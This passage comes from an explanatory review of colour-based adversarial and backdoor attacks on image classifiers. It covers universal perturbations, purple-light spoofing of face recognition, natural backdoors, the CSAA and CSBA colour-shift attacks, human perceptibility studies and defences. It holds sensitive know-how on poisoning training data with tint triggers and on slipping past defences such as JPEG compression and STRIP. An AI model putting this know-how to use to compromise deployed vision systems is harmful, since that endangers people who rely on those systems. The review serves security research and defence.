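2. Add v to an image. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change that would alter it, and add that change to v.
3. Cut back any component of v that exceeds ξ.
4. Move on to the next image, and keep going through the set until v changes the label on enough of them.

A pattern made from 10,000 sample images changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 unseen ImageNet pictures, depending on which of six networks it was made for. For GoogLeNet, a pattern made from only 500 sample images, fewer than one per class, still worked on over 30% of unseen pictures. Patterns also transferred between networks, and the one made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five.

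Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not choose a target class, but most of the altered pictures were given one of a few "dominant labels". They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a change in almost any direction tends to end in one of them. Applying one fixed change to many images can therefore make a clean model give many different objects the same wrong label, as a backdoor would.

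A uniform RGB shift is a special case of such a pattern, with the same three numbers at every pixel. A general pattern for a 224 × 224 image has 150,528 adjustable numbers, so its success doesn't show that a uniform shift, with only three, would also work.

### Fixed colours that fool clean models

The most direct evidence on colour comes from face recognition. Many systems include an anti-spoofing model, which decides whether the camera sees a real face or, for example, a printed photograph. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, fooled such a model by shining coloured light on a print. Their attack, AdvColor, first simulates the light on a computer. It converts each pixel to a grey value and multiplies that value by a colour (r, g, b):

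y = 0.30R + 0.59G + 0.11B

(R′, G′, B′) = (ry, gy, by)

A purple filter of (1, 0, 1) turns the brown pixel (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) into (0.44, 0, 0.44) and the blue pixel (0.30, 0.50, 0.80) into (0.47, 0, 0.47). The filter replaces the original colours with purple of varying brightness, whereas a uniform shift preserves the differences between colours.

AdvColor uses a particle swarm to find a filter for each photograph, but many of the filters converged on a few similar colours, notably purple. Cao and colleagues therefore chose three fixed colours and shone light of each colour on prints, without any further search. Purple worked best, fooling the anti-spoofing model in 95% of photographs with the lamp at 30 degrees to the print. The other two colours fooled it in 83% and 77%, while prints under ordinary light fooled it only 7% of the time. In 87% of photographs, the purple-lit print also passed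 the system's other checks and matched the right person.

The effect varied with the set-up. When the camera rather than the lamp stood at 30 degrees, purple fooled the model in 60% of photographs and the entire system in 42%. On a second anti-spoofing model, trained on a different collection of faces, purple succeeded on 31.6% of images and the second colour on 10.5%. Two commercial systems accepted only 10.6% and 3.2% of prints under randomly chosen colours, though Cao and colleagues could not optimise the colours for those systems.

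The anti-spoofing model has only two classes, so any error on a print is the error the attacker wants. A classifier with 1,000 classes is a harder test. Hu and Shi applied 27 of their simulated colour films, all at the same moderate strength (0.4), to 50,000 ImageNet pictures, and every film lowered the accuracy of ResNet50. The purple film, with RGB values of (255, 0, 255), lowered it the most, by 36.6 points to 49.3%. This film alone therefore made the model misclassify at least about 43% of the pictures it had labelled correctly.

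In a separate test at the same strength, Hu and Shi's attack succeeded on 54.6% of correctly classified pictures. If they searched for a colour for each picture in that test, as in their main attack, the search gained little over always using purple. They acknowledge that the films also make pictures look hazy, so lost contrast may explain part of the attack's success.

Cao and colleagues point out that purple came first in both studies. Perhaps neither model had learned to deal with a strong purple cast because it is rare in ordinary photographs. But the two studies used very different tasks and filters, so they are weak evidence that purple is special.

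Neither result shows that one colour can force a chosen label among many. Hu and Shi measured accuracy and did not count how often a film produced a particular class. In one of their examples, a blue film caused a mud turtle to be classified as a jellyfish. They cite earlier work that attributes this kind of error to the blue backgrounds in most of ImageNet's jellyfish pictures. A colour can therefore favour one class in a clean model if the two happen to occur together in the training photographs.

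### What the random baselines show

Experiments with random shifts also provide evidence about fixed ones. If each picture gets one randomly drawn shift, the model's expected error rate is the average of the error rates that the possible shifts would each cause if applied to every picture. At least one fixed shift must therefore cause an error rate at least as high as that average.

While testing defences, Jiang and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 picture one random colour shift, with each component between −0.2 and 0.2, and their clean model's accuracy fell from 90% to 69%. Because random shifts produced 31% errors on average, some single shift in that range must mislabel at least 31% of the pictures, apart from chance variation. The same argument applies to the first try of the 2018 search, a random change of hue that fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of pictures. Both figures are lower limits,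 and the worst fixed shift could be much more harmful than the average one.

The journal article also compares its particle swarm with a "random-selection" method, both for the adversarial attack and for the backdoor. The table shows the success rates of random selection, in per cent, and how many points the swarm added:

| Pictures | Random shift on a clean model (any wrong label) | Added by the search | Random trigger in a backdoored model (target class) | Added by the search |
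|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.1 | 38.6 | 92.0 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.2 | 35.9 | 83.5 | 12.7 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 67.7 | 31.9 | 91.3 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet | 68.9 | 27.6 | 87.1 | 11.1 |

The search for an effective colour shift matters much more for the adversarial attack, because a clean model has fixed weaknesses and the attacker has to find one. The backdoor attacker can choose almost any tint and let training create the weakness.

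Random shifts fooled the clean models on between 44% and 65% of the pictures they had classified correctly, assuming the pictures they had already got wrong stayed wrong.

Jiang and colleagues do not say whether each picture got only one random shift, so we cannot conclude that one fixed shift can fool a clean CIFAR-10 model on at least 59% of pictures. They also do not give the range from which the shifts were drawn or say whether the random shifts had to meet the similarity limits that apply to CSAA.

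The earlier experiment suggests that the baseline used either larger shifts or several tries per picture, since single shifts within ±0.2 produced an error rate of only 31%. Those shifts were already large by the standards of CSAA. One of its three limits, on the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), allows a mean squared change of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an RGB shift without clipping, the mean squared change is

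(t₁² + t₂² + t₃²) / 3

If each component is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, this quantity averages 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.013, which is over the limit. A baseline that obeyed the limits and drew only once would therefore probably have done much worse than 59%, so the 39 points that the search added on CIFAR-10 may understate its value.

The article also does not say how many triggers the backdoor baseline averages over. Each poisoned model needs one fixed trigger, so every figure could come from a single trigger that happened to work unusually well or badly.

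### Backdoors that nobody planted

A clean model may have a weakness that works just like a backdoor, with one transformation that sends most images to one chosen class. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call this a natural backdoor. Their definition has four conditions:

- The model is accurate on ordinary images.
- Some transformation makes it give the target class.
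- The same transformation works on most images.
- People still recognise the original object.

The definition also covers planted backdoors, because it applies regardless of how the weakness arose. Unlike the definition of a universal perturbation, it requires a target class and allows large, visible changes.

Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 ordinary models for images, text and computer code and found 315 natural backdoors in them. One, a patch covering 0.9% of the image, made a VGG16 network give the target class for 93.8% of the ImageNet validation set.

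To find such triggers, the attacker writes the transformation as a formula with adjustable numbers and uses gradients to tune those numbers on a small set of images (100 in most of the CIFAR-10 tests). The loss rewards the target class and penalises changes that are too large. The attacker needs the model's weights but does not change its training data.

Two of the trigger types resemble colour attacks. The filter type applies a single convolutional layer to the whole picture, which can imitate a photo filter. The other type imitates DFST (deep feature space trojan), a planted backdoor that gives pictures the look of a sunrise. It alters an internal representation of the picture and converts the result back into an image. Across 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, filter triggers caused an average of 68.0% of pictures to be classified as the target class, compared with 89.8% for DFST-type triggers.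 The filter results ranged from 29.5% in one VGG11 network to 94.4% in another.

These rates somewhat overstate the transformations' success. They are the highest that Tao and colleagues found for each model, apparently among the five or six target classes they tried, and they cover the complete test set, a tenth of which already belonged to the target class. The transformations are also more flexible than a uniform colour shift. A convolutional layer can add a constant to every pixel, as a uniform shift does, but it can also mix the colour channels and, depending on its size, blur or sharpen the picture. The 68.0% therefore does not measure how well a uniform shift, which is set by only three numbers, would do.

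The main cause seems to be the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on all three of a set of CIFAR-10 networks, then tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers still worked on over 70% of pictures. The filter-like trigger aimed at all classes was weaker, but still changed the labels of about half the pictures on three of the networks. Tao and colleagues suspect that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same accidental cues, just as a network trained on jellyfish pictures with blue backgrounds would learn to associate blue with jellyfish.

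Natural backdoors also make it harder to detect planted ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that a detector may flag a clean model because it has a natural backdoor, and proposes that models with more natural vulnerabilities will cause more false alarms.

### Testing the same shift on a clean model

To measure how much of a colour shift's effect comes from poisoning, a researcher can train a clean model with the same design, settings and data, but without the poisoned examples. The researcher then applies the same shift to the same pictures and compares how often each model gives the target class. A high success rate in the poisoned model alone does not show how much the poisoning contributed.

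In an invented example, the target class is "speed limit" and the test set has 1,000 pictures of other signs. The models label this many of them "speed limit":

| Model | Without the tint | With the tint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 30 |
| Backdoored | 5 | 970 |

The tint adds 965 such labels in the backdoored model and 25 in the clean one, so the poisoning accounts for 965 − 25 = 940 of them. If the clean model had instead given the label to 650 tinted pictures, the tint alone would add 645, and the poisoning would account for only 320. The published attack success rate would be 97% in both cases.

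The comparison has to count only predictions of the target class, not all errors. In the first case, the clean model might mislabel 500 of the tinted pictures but label only 30 of them "speed limit". Counting every error would make the tint look like a large general weakness, although it rarely produced the label the attacker wanted. The researcher should also repeat the test with several target classes, since one of them may be a dominant label, and with several clean models, since training involves chance.

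Neither the journal article by Jiang and colleagues nor *Appendix for Color Backdoor* reports this control. For models without a backdoor, both give accuracy on ordinary pictures but show a dash in place of the success rate.

The control is especially relevant to CSBA because its trigger search prefers shifts that quickly lead a surrogate network to the target class. The search could therefore select a tint that already pushes pictures towards that class, and poisoning would then strengthen the effect. On CIFAR-10 the target is the first class, "airplane", and many photographs of aeroplanes have a blue or pale background. A pale blue tint might bring some pictures closer to the target without any poisoning.

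Even so, poisoning very likely causes most of the effect, since the 2018 search rarely reached a chosen class in clean ImageNet models. The random baselines also give a rough lower limit on poisoning's contribution. Clean models mislabelled 59% of CIFAR-10 pictures, so they cannot have given the target class to more than that, while random triggers in backdoored models succeeded on 92%. If the two experiments used similar shifts, poisoning added at least 33 points. The corresponding minimums are 21 points on CIFAR-100, 24 on traffic signs and 18 on ImageNet. But the adversarial tests used RGB and the backdoor tests used LUV, so the shifts may not have been comparable.

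### Triggers that depend on the image

A backdoor trigger can also differ from one picture to the next. An input-aware attack uses two generator networks. The attacker trains the first beforehand to set the trigger's shape and position for each picture. The second produces the pattern that fills it. Dunnett and colleagues note that the attack prevents a trigger made for one picture from working on another. The attacker has to control the whole training process because the pattern generator is trained together with the classifier.

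The sample-specific backdoor attack (SSBA) requires only poisoned data. It uses a generator to hide a short string, such as the number of the target class, in each picture as a faint pattern. The string can stay the same, but the pattern varies with the picture.

In both attacks the trigger varies with the image, but a fixed rule produces it. The attacker can compute the altered picture from x and g(x), where g is the generator, without querying the victim's model. CSAA has no such rule, so the attacker has to query that model to find each t(x).

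Backdoor attacks with varying triggers usually require more access than those with static triggers. Dunnett and colleagues classify nine prominent backdoor attacks. All four with static triggers work by data poisoning alone. Of the five with varying triggers, SSBA also needs only data poisoning, while the other four need control of training.

One of those four is BppAttack, which applies the same rounding rule to every picture but changes each picture's pixels differently. DFST similarly gives every picture the same sunrise style through different pixel changes. These two are the nearest colour cases, but none of the nine attacks or the colour backdoors described above uses a separate uniform shift for each picture.

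Such an attack seems possible, however. Suppose that the attacker shifts every poisoned picture so that its average colour becomes a secret value m. If μ(x) is the original average, the shift is

t(x) = m − μ(x)

Suppose each picture is shifted so that its average colour becomes m = (0.55, 0.45, 0.60). A picture with an average of (0.50, 0.48, 0.52) gets the shift (0.05, −0.03, 0.08), and one with an average of (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) gets (−0.05, 0.05, 0.10). Swapping the shifts would give both pictures the wrong average. The network would have to learn the average colour as the trigger, and whether it would do so reliably is untested.

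The triggers discussed so far either appear in the training data or come from the same rule as those that do. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) poison the training data with a single trigger, the anchor, then activate the backdoor with other triggers that the victim's model has never seen. They use a surrogate model to choose an anchor whose poisoned pictures have similar internal representations, and keep only the variants whose representations are close to the anchor's. They report high success rates for the variants, only slightly below the anchor's.

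Their analysis gives a condition for a variant to work. Let γ be the lead of the target class's score over the next highest at the centre of the anchor's representations, and let ρ be the greatest distance from that centre that nearly all pictures with the variant stay within. If no score changes by more than L per unit of distance, the target's score can fall by at most Lρ and a rival's can rise by at most Lρ. The target class therefore stays ahead if

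2Lρ < γ

With invented values of γ = 6 and L = 2, a variant works as long as its pictures stay within a distance of 1.5.

Feng and colleagues measure the loss as the anchor's success rate minus the family's. We can estimate this loss for colour from a defence test in which Jiang and colleagues added a random second shift to triggered pictures. On CIFAR-10, second shifts of up to 0.1 per component lowered the success rate from 97.6% to about 82%, a loss of roughly 16 points. With second shifts of up to 0.2, the rate was either 64% or 73%. It is unclear which, because two columns of the published results appear to be swapped. The colour backdoor therefore also responds to tints near the one used to plant it, but less reliably the further they are from it.

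## Do people notice the changed colours?

In tests, people looking for altered pictures usually noticed the colour changes. However, those tests used adversarial attacks that can shift colours a long way. Jiang and colleagues limit their shifts, and no study seems to have shown such limited shifts to people. The claim that these shifts go unnoticed therefore rests on numerical similarity measures and example pictures.

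### Who might see the pictures?

An adversarial image has to escape notice only when the attacker uses it. The person who sees it, such as a website moderator, usually has no original to compare it with. In a self-driving car, perhaps nobody looks at the camera image.

Like a colour shift on a single image, a colour backdoor has to escape notice during inference, when the finished model is in use, but it also has to escape notice earlier, in the training set. In their conference paper, Jiang and colleagues require triggered pictures to look natural enough "to evade human inspection during inference". But a natural-looking tint doesn't hide the false labels from a developer who looks through the target class. In ImageNet, the mislabelled pictures would outnumber the real members of that class by about fifty to one.

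The poisoned pictures also share a tint. A warm cast in one photograph could be evening light, but the same cast in 2,500 photographs with the same label is suspicious. A clean-label attack would avoid the wrong labels, but its poisoned pictures would still share a tint.

Some backdoor attacks use a weaker trigger in training than at test time. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* that how visible the trigger appears then depends on which version a researcher measures. CSBA uses the same colour shift both times, so one measurement covers both.

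### Three measures of similarity

Jiang and colleagues limit their shifts with three measures that compare an altered picture with its original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change over all colour components of all pixels. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE) decibels (dB)

A higher value means a smaller change. The limit is at least 20 dB, which is the cap of 0.01 on the mean squared change mentioned earlier, or a root-mean-square change of 0.1. Without clipping, the RGB shift (0.05, −0.03, 0.08) gives

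MSE = (0.0025 + 0.0009 + 0.0064) / 3 ≈ 0.0033, so PSNR ≈ 24.9 dB

which is well within the limit. The 2018 random search has no such limit. A hue shift of one third, which turns a red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) green, gives only 6.2 dB in a picture made up of such pixels.

PSNR measures how much the pixel values change, not how visible the change is. A white 3 × 3 square on a black 32 × 32 picture scores 20.6 dB and would pass a 20 dB limit, although anyone could see it. The eye also responds differently to different colours. Under the same limit, an attacker can add 0.17 to a single channel. By the usual formula for converting colour to grey, this raises the brightness by about 0.10 if the channel is green but only 0.02 if it is blue. Wu and colleagues complain that designers of backdoor triggers neglect such differences between human vision and the way computers store colour.

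The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures. If a window has average μ and variance σ² in the original, μ′ and σ′² in the altered picture, and covariance s between the two, then

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1, and the limit is at least 0.90.

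A uniform RGB shift without clipping changes neither the variance nor the pattern within a window, so s = σ² = σ′². The second factors in the numerator and denominator then cancel, and only the change in averages can lower the score. If a channel's average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, SSIM is still about 0.98, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it to 0.80. SSIM therefore restricts such shifts very little except in dark areas.

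Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both pictures through a neural network trained for another task and adds up the weighted squared differences between their internal features at several layers. Its designers chose the weights to match people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. Identical pictures score 0, and the limit is 0.02. One passage of the journal article gives 0.06, but the article's list of settings and *Appendix for Color Backdoor* both give 0.02.

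When a shift breaks a limit, the search penalises it by the size of the excess. Jiang and colleagues intend their weights to balance the three measures, but their formula weights each measure by its share of the total excess. This favours PSNR, whose values are much larger. If every shift in the swarm has a PSNR of 18, an SSIM of 0.85 and an LPIPS of 0.05, the excesses are 2, 0.05 and 0.03, and PSNR gets 96% of the weight. The error matters less because a shift that meets all three limits always ranks above one that doesn't.

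### What tighter limits cost the attacker

Jiang and colleagues tested both attacks on ImageNet in LUV with five sets of limits. The second column of the table converts each PSNR limit into the largest root-mean-square change it allows:

| Limits (PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS) | Change allowed by PSNR | CSAA success rate (%) | CSBA success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 0.88, 0.024 | 0.158 | 98.10 | 99.13 |
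| 18, 0.89, 0.022 | 0.126 | 96.31 | 98.55 |
| 20, 0.90, 0.020 (default) | 0.100 | 95.25 | 98.16 |
| 22, 0.91, 0.018 | 0.079 | 91.77 | 95.43 |
| 24, 0.92, 0.016 | 0.063 | 85.82 | 90.66 |

The strictest limits lower the adversarial attack's success rate by 12.3 points compared with the loosest, and the backdoor's by 8.5 points. The backdoor's rate may drop less because training can make the model more sensitive to a weak tint. Both attacks still work on most pictures at 24 dB, so the table doesn't show how faint a tint could become before they fail. All three limits change together, so it is also unclear which of them restricts the attacks.

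The direct evidence that the changed pictures look natural is a set of examples. Jiang and colleagues judge that their triggered pictures look more natural than those from three other backdoor attacks, one of which uses a photo filter, and would get past a defender who has never seen the originals. They report no ratings by other people. Gong and colleagues likewise describe the pictures from their RGB-filter backdoor as "unnoticeable to humans".

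### What 346 people noticed

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six adversarial attacks on 346 people, with a separate group for each attack. Three of the attacks change colours: the 2018 hue and saturation shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), use diffusion models.

The participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and a practice round. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The pictures were unlabelled, and the real and altered ones were drawn separately at random, so participants could not compare most of the altered pictures with their originals. Six further items were attention checks.

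The photographs came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet pictures that the victim model classified correctly with high confidence. The model was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, meaning it had learned from images with small hostile pixel changes of up to 4/255. Participants rated only altered pictures that had fooled the model.

An ordinary significance test can't show that real and altered pictures look alike, because a failure to find a difference may only mean that there were too few ratings. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. It starts from the assumption that the two averages differ by more than a set margin, and an attack passes only if the ratings rule this out. With a margin of 0.2 points, the ratings have to support

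−0.2 ≤ (average for real pictures) − (average for altered pictures) ≤ 0.2

They chose the margin by drawing random groups of 50 participants and measuring how much the average for real pictures varied between groups. All six attacks failed:

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift (2018) | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
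| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin. The groups that rated AdvPP and ACA were also less sure about the real photographs and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19, which suggests these two attacks were harder to spot.

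The oldest and simplest colour attack was the least noticeable of the three, but it fooled the model on only one picture in seven. Natural Color Fool fooled it on nine in ten and was the most noticeable of all. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the model is unrelated to how noticeable it is. However, their figures suggest that more successful attacks are easier to notice. The rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.71, where 1 would mean that both put the attacks in the same order. Six attacks are too few to settle the question, but such a trade-off would be consistent with the effect of tighter limits on CSAA and CSBA.

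### Do the measures agree with people?

Fazlija and colleagues also scored the attacks with eight automated measures and combined the rankings. Natural Color Fool ranked first, while AdvPP and ACA, which had the two smallest gaps in the human ratings, ranked last. The number of pictures may explain some of this, because several of the measures compare whole collections, and one of them, the Fréchet distance, tends to be too high for small samples. Natural Color Fool had about 2,700 successful pictures and AdvPP had only 241.

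Fazlija and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate analysis by comparing each altered picture with its own original. They calculated 15 measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and checked whether they ranked the pictures from each attack in the same order as people did. For the hue and saturation shift, the best measure had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings, and SSIM was the worst at 0.07. For Natural Color Fool, the best measure was PSNR, with a correlation of only 0.15.

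These results weaken the case for using the three measures in place of human judgement. They don't show that the limits are useless, because people rated most of the Natural Color Fool pictures very low, which left little variation for any measure to predict. A PSNR limit can still exclude the most garish pictures even if it can't rank the others.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, matched human judgements better on the colour attacks. It rated 89% to 95% of the altered pictures negatively and 96% of the real ones positively. This kind of check costs less than a fifth of a cent per picture, so it could cover far more of a training set than a person could.

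### How far do the results apply to small colour shifts?

The choice of victim model probably made the colour changes in *SCOOTER*'s pictures more noticeable. An attack may need larger changes to fool a model with adversarial training, and the 2018 search allows larger saturation shifts the longer it fails. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that the colour changes are more obvious in their pictures than in the examples that the attacks' inventors published.

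They respond by testing the same pictures on four ordinary classifiers. How real a picture looked had almost no correlation with how many of the classifiers it fooled, which they take as a sign that their findings don't depend on which model is attacked. But all of those pictures had been made to fool the resistant model, so to answer the objection they would have to attack an ordinary model and ask people to rate the results. They did test a seventh attack, which makes its pictures on other models and keeps the changes small. It also failed, with a gap of 1.01, and fooled the resistant model on only 3.6% of pictures.

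The participants in *SCOOTER* also knew that some pictures were altered, and were told to count unusual colouring as a modification. The study therefore measures whether people can spot altered pictures when they try. This is a harder test for the attacker than everyday use, where a driver or website user has no such warning. *SCOOTER* includes neither CSAA nor any backdoor attack.

An earlier study of cAdv shows how much the test method matters. Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 online workers pairs of pictures, one real and one altered, for three seconds and asked them to choose the realistic one. They chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time for the best version of the attack, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *SCOOTER*, where people could take as long as they liked, cAdv scored −1.67. The earlier study also attacked an ordinary ResNet50, so its colour changes may really have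 been less visible.

In the earlier study, results for different kinds of pictures varied widely around the average. With a slightly more colourful version of cAdv, workers chose the altered picture 65% of the time for a merganser, a kind of duck, and 30% for a photocopier. The figures for nearly invisible pixel changes were similar, at 75% and 27%, so the workers' choices seem to have depended partly on what the pictures showed. Bhattad and colleagues dismissed the 2018 hue and saturation shift as unrealistic, but participants in *SCOOTER* found it less noticeable than cAdv.

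### Human tests of other backdoor triggers

Researchers have tested whether people notice backdoor triggers that don't shift colours. *WaNet* (2021) warps the image slightly. Forty people learned how the attack works and then tried to tell 25 original traffic sign pictures from 25 warped copies. They were wrong about 28% of all the pictures and 38.6% of the warped ones, which implies they were wrong about roughly 17% of the originals. Guessing would give 50%. For the hardest to spot of the earlier triggers in the same test, the overall error rate was only about 7%.

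*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a trigger that was even harder to see. Twenty people who knew what backdoor triggers typically look like tried to pick out the one poisoned picture in each group of five and did no better than chance.

We can't infer from either result how visible a uniform tint is, because people may be better or worse at noticing a tint than a bent outline. People in both tests also judged the pictures by appearance alone, whereas a developer who inspects a training set can also see the labels.

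## Which defences stop which attack?

A defender can act on the training data, the training process, the finished model or each incoming picture. An adversarial colour shift leaves no trace in the data or the weights, so the defender has to change how the model is trained or how it handles incoming pictures. With a colour backdoor, the defender can look for signs of the attack at all four points. Most defences tried so far do little against either attack, because they look for fine pixel noise or a small patch. The most effective one so far converts each picture to greyscale and then recolours it, but it does not remove changes in brightness.

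### Filters against pixel noise

Jiang and colleagues passed attacked ImageNet pictures through four filters before classifying them. JPEG compression at 75% quality discards fine detail. A super-resolution network redraws the picture with sharper detail. A median filter replaces each pixel by the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Diffusion denoising adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear too. For comparison, they tested projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes each pixel slightly. The table shows the results in per cent:

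| Filter | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | PGD success rate | CSAA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| JPEG compression | 68.7 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Super-resolution | 66.3 | 81.7 | 93.8 |
| Median filter | 69.5 | 83.1 | 93.4 |
| Diffusion denoising | 67.2 | 65.9 | 94.0 |

The published averages are 94.64% for CSAA and 84.04% for PGD, but they include the unfiltered case. Over the four filters alone, the averages are 94.2% and 80.6%. On traffic signs, CSAA stayed at or above 96.9% under every filter.

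The filters don't remove a uniform shift. Adding t to nine neighbouring values raises their median by exactly t, so the median filter passes the shift on unchanged. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores an average and a set of finer patterns for each. At the usual settings for 75% quality, it keeps the average to within about half a brightness level out of 256 and rounds the finer patterns much more coarsely. A shift of 0.05 is about 13 levels and affects only the average, so JPEG largely preserves it. Super-resolution and denoising networks learn to repair detail while keeping the overall colours, so they tend to keep the shift too.

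### Detectors of adversarial pictures

Some defences try to recognise an attacked picture instead of repairing it. One measures local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how data points spread out around a given point. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from a picture's internal representation to its k nearest neighbours, the usual estimate is

LID = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

Pixel noise tends to push a picture out of the region where natural pictures lie, which raises the estimate. A simple classifier then learns to separate high estimates from low ones. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it detected PGD with 90% to 93% accuracy but CSAA with only 35% to 40%.

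Spectral Defense uses a Fourier transform to break a picture into waves of different frequencies, from a constant level to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel, and examines how strong each wave is. It scored 96% to 99% on PGD and 31% to 35% on CSAA. A uniform RGB shift changes only the constant level of each channel. Average colour also varies a great deal between ordinary photographs, so an unusual constant level is weak evidence of an attack.

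Scores this far below 50% are odd, because if half the test pictures were clean, reversing every verdict would make a detector right 60% to 69% of the time. Jiang and colleagues do not define the measure, so the figures may be the share of attacked pictures that each detector caught rather than overall accuracy. Either way, neither detector is much use against CSAA as it stands.

### Filters against backdoor triggers

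Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for backdoors on CIFAR-10. DeepSweep retrains the backdoored model briefly on transformed pictures and then transforms the incoming ones too. ShrinkPad shrinks each picture by two pixels and fills the border with black. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
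| Fixed patch (BadNet) | 100.0 | 54.6 | 75.2 | 41.6 |
| Small pixel changes (L2-norm) | 99.9 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 96.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 13.1 |
| Photo filter | 99.1 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 23.2 |
| Uniform shift (CSBA) | 97.6 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 96.9 |

The colour shift had the highest success rate of the attacks under all three defences. DeepSweep weakened it the most, but the attack still succeeded 88% of the time on this dataset and 82% on CIFAR-100. JPEG compression lowered the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary images by eight points and the attack's success rate by less than one point.

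ShrinkPad works by moving the trigger. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, which introduced it, found that moving a 3 × 3 patch by two or three pixels cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%. A stronger version that shrinks the picture by four pixels cut the rate to under 2%. A tint survives this because every pixel outside the black border is still tinted.

The photo filter worked about as well as the optimised shift until the images were compressed, which weakened the filter far more than the shift. Jiang and colleagues attribute the shift's robustness to their particle swarm search, which they say looks for robust triggers as well as effective ones. But the search scores triggers only on the surrogate's early loss and the similarity penalty, and doesn't test them on compressed images. The shift probably survives because JPEG preserves the average of each block of pixels, however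 the attacker chose the shift. This doesn't explain why the photo filter, which also changes the whole image, is so fragile.

STRIP tests an image by blending it with several clean ones and classifying the blends. A patch trigger usually remains visible in every blend, so a backdoored model keeps predicting the target class. STRIP measures this consistency with the entropy of the predictions, H = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes are equally likely. Low entropy across the blends is a sign of a trigger.

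Blending weakens a colour shift. If x carries the shift t and q is a clean picture, an equal blend is

½(x + t) + ½q = ½(x + q) + ½t

Blending leaves only half the shift, mixed with the colours of q. Jiang and colleagues found that tinted and ordinary pictures gave nearly the same entropies, because the blends no longer activated the backdoor. STRIP can detect a trigger only if it survives blending, so it misses this one. JPEG compression also fails, because the trigger survives it.

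### Fewer colours and random shifts

Jiang and colleagues also designed defences against colour attacks. One reduces the number of levels in each colour channel, the same operation that BppAttack uses as its trigger. With 4 bits per channel, or 16 levels, both attacks still succeeded on 96% to 97% of CIFAR-10 pictures. With 2 bits, the clean model's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, and both attacks still succeeded on more than 93%. Rounding moves pixels up or down but hardly changes a picture's average colour.

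Another defence adds a random shift of its own to every incoming picture. The next table shows how many percentage points this took off accuracy and off the success rate:

| Pictures | Range per component | Clean model: accuracy lost | CSAA: success rate lost | Backdoored model: accuracy lost | CSBA: success rate lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ±0.1 | 3.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±0.2 | 21.0 | 21.1 | 25.6 | 25.0 |
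| CIFAR-100 | ±0.1 | 8.5 | 18.4 | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ±0.2 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 33.3 |

The backdoor figures are corrected for the apparent column swap mentioned earlier. On CIFAR-100 the swap is clear, because the model would otherwise be more accurate with small random shifts than without them. On CIFAR-10 it is only probable. Jiang and colleagues say that accuracy sometimes falls further than the success rate, which is true of their figures only if the CIFAR-10 columns are swapped too.

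On CIFAR-10, wide shifts reduce accuracy as much as they reduce the attacks' success rate. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100 and for narrow shifts, but even the best result leaves a success rate of 63%. The effect is also unpredictable. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the ±0.1 test 50 times against the backdoor, the success rate dropped sharply in some runs, stayed high in others and occasionally rose.

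### Turning pictures grey and recolouring them

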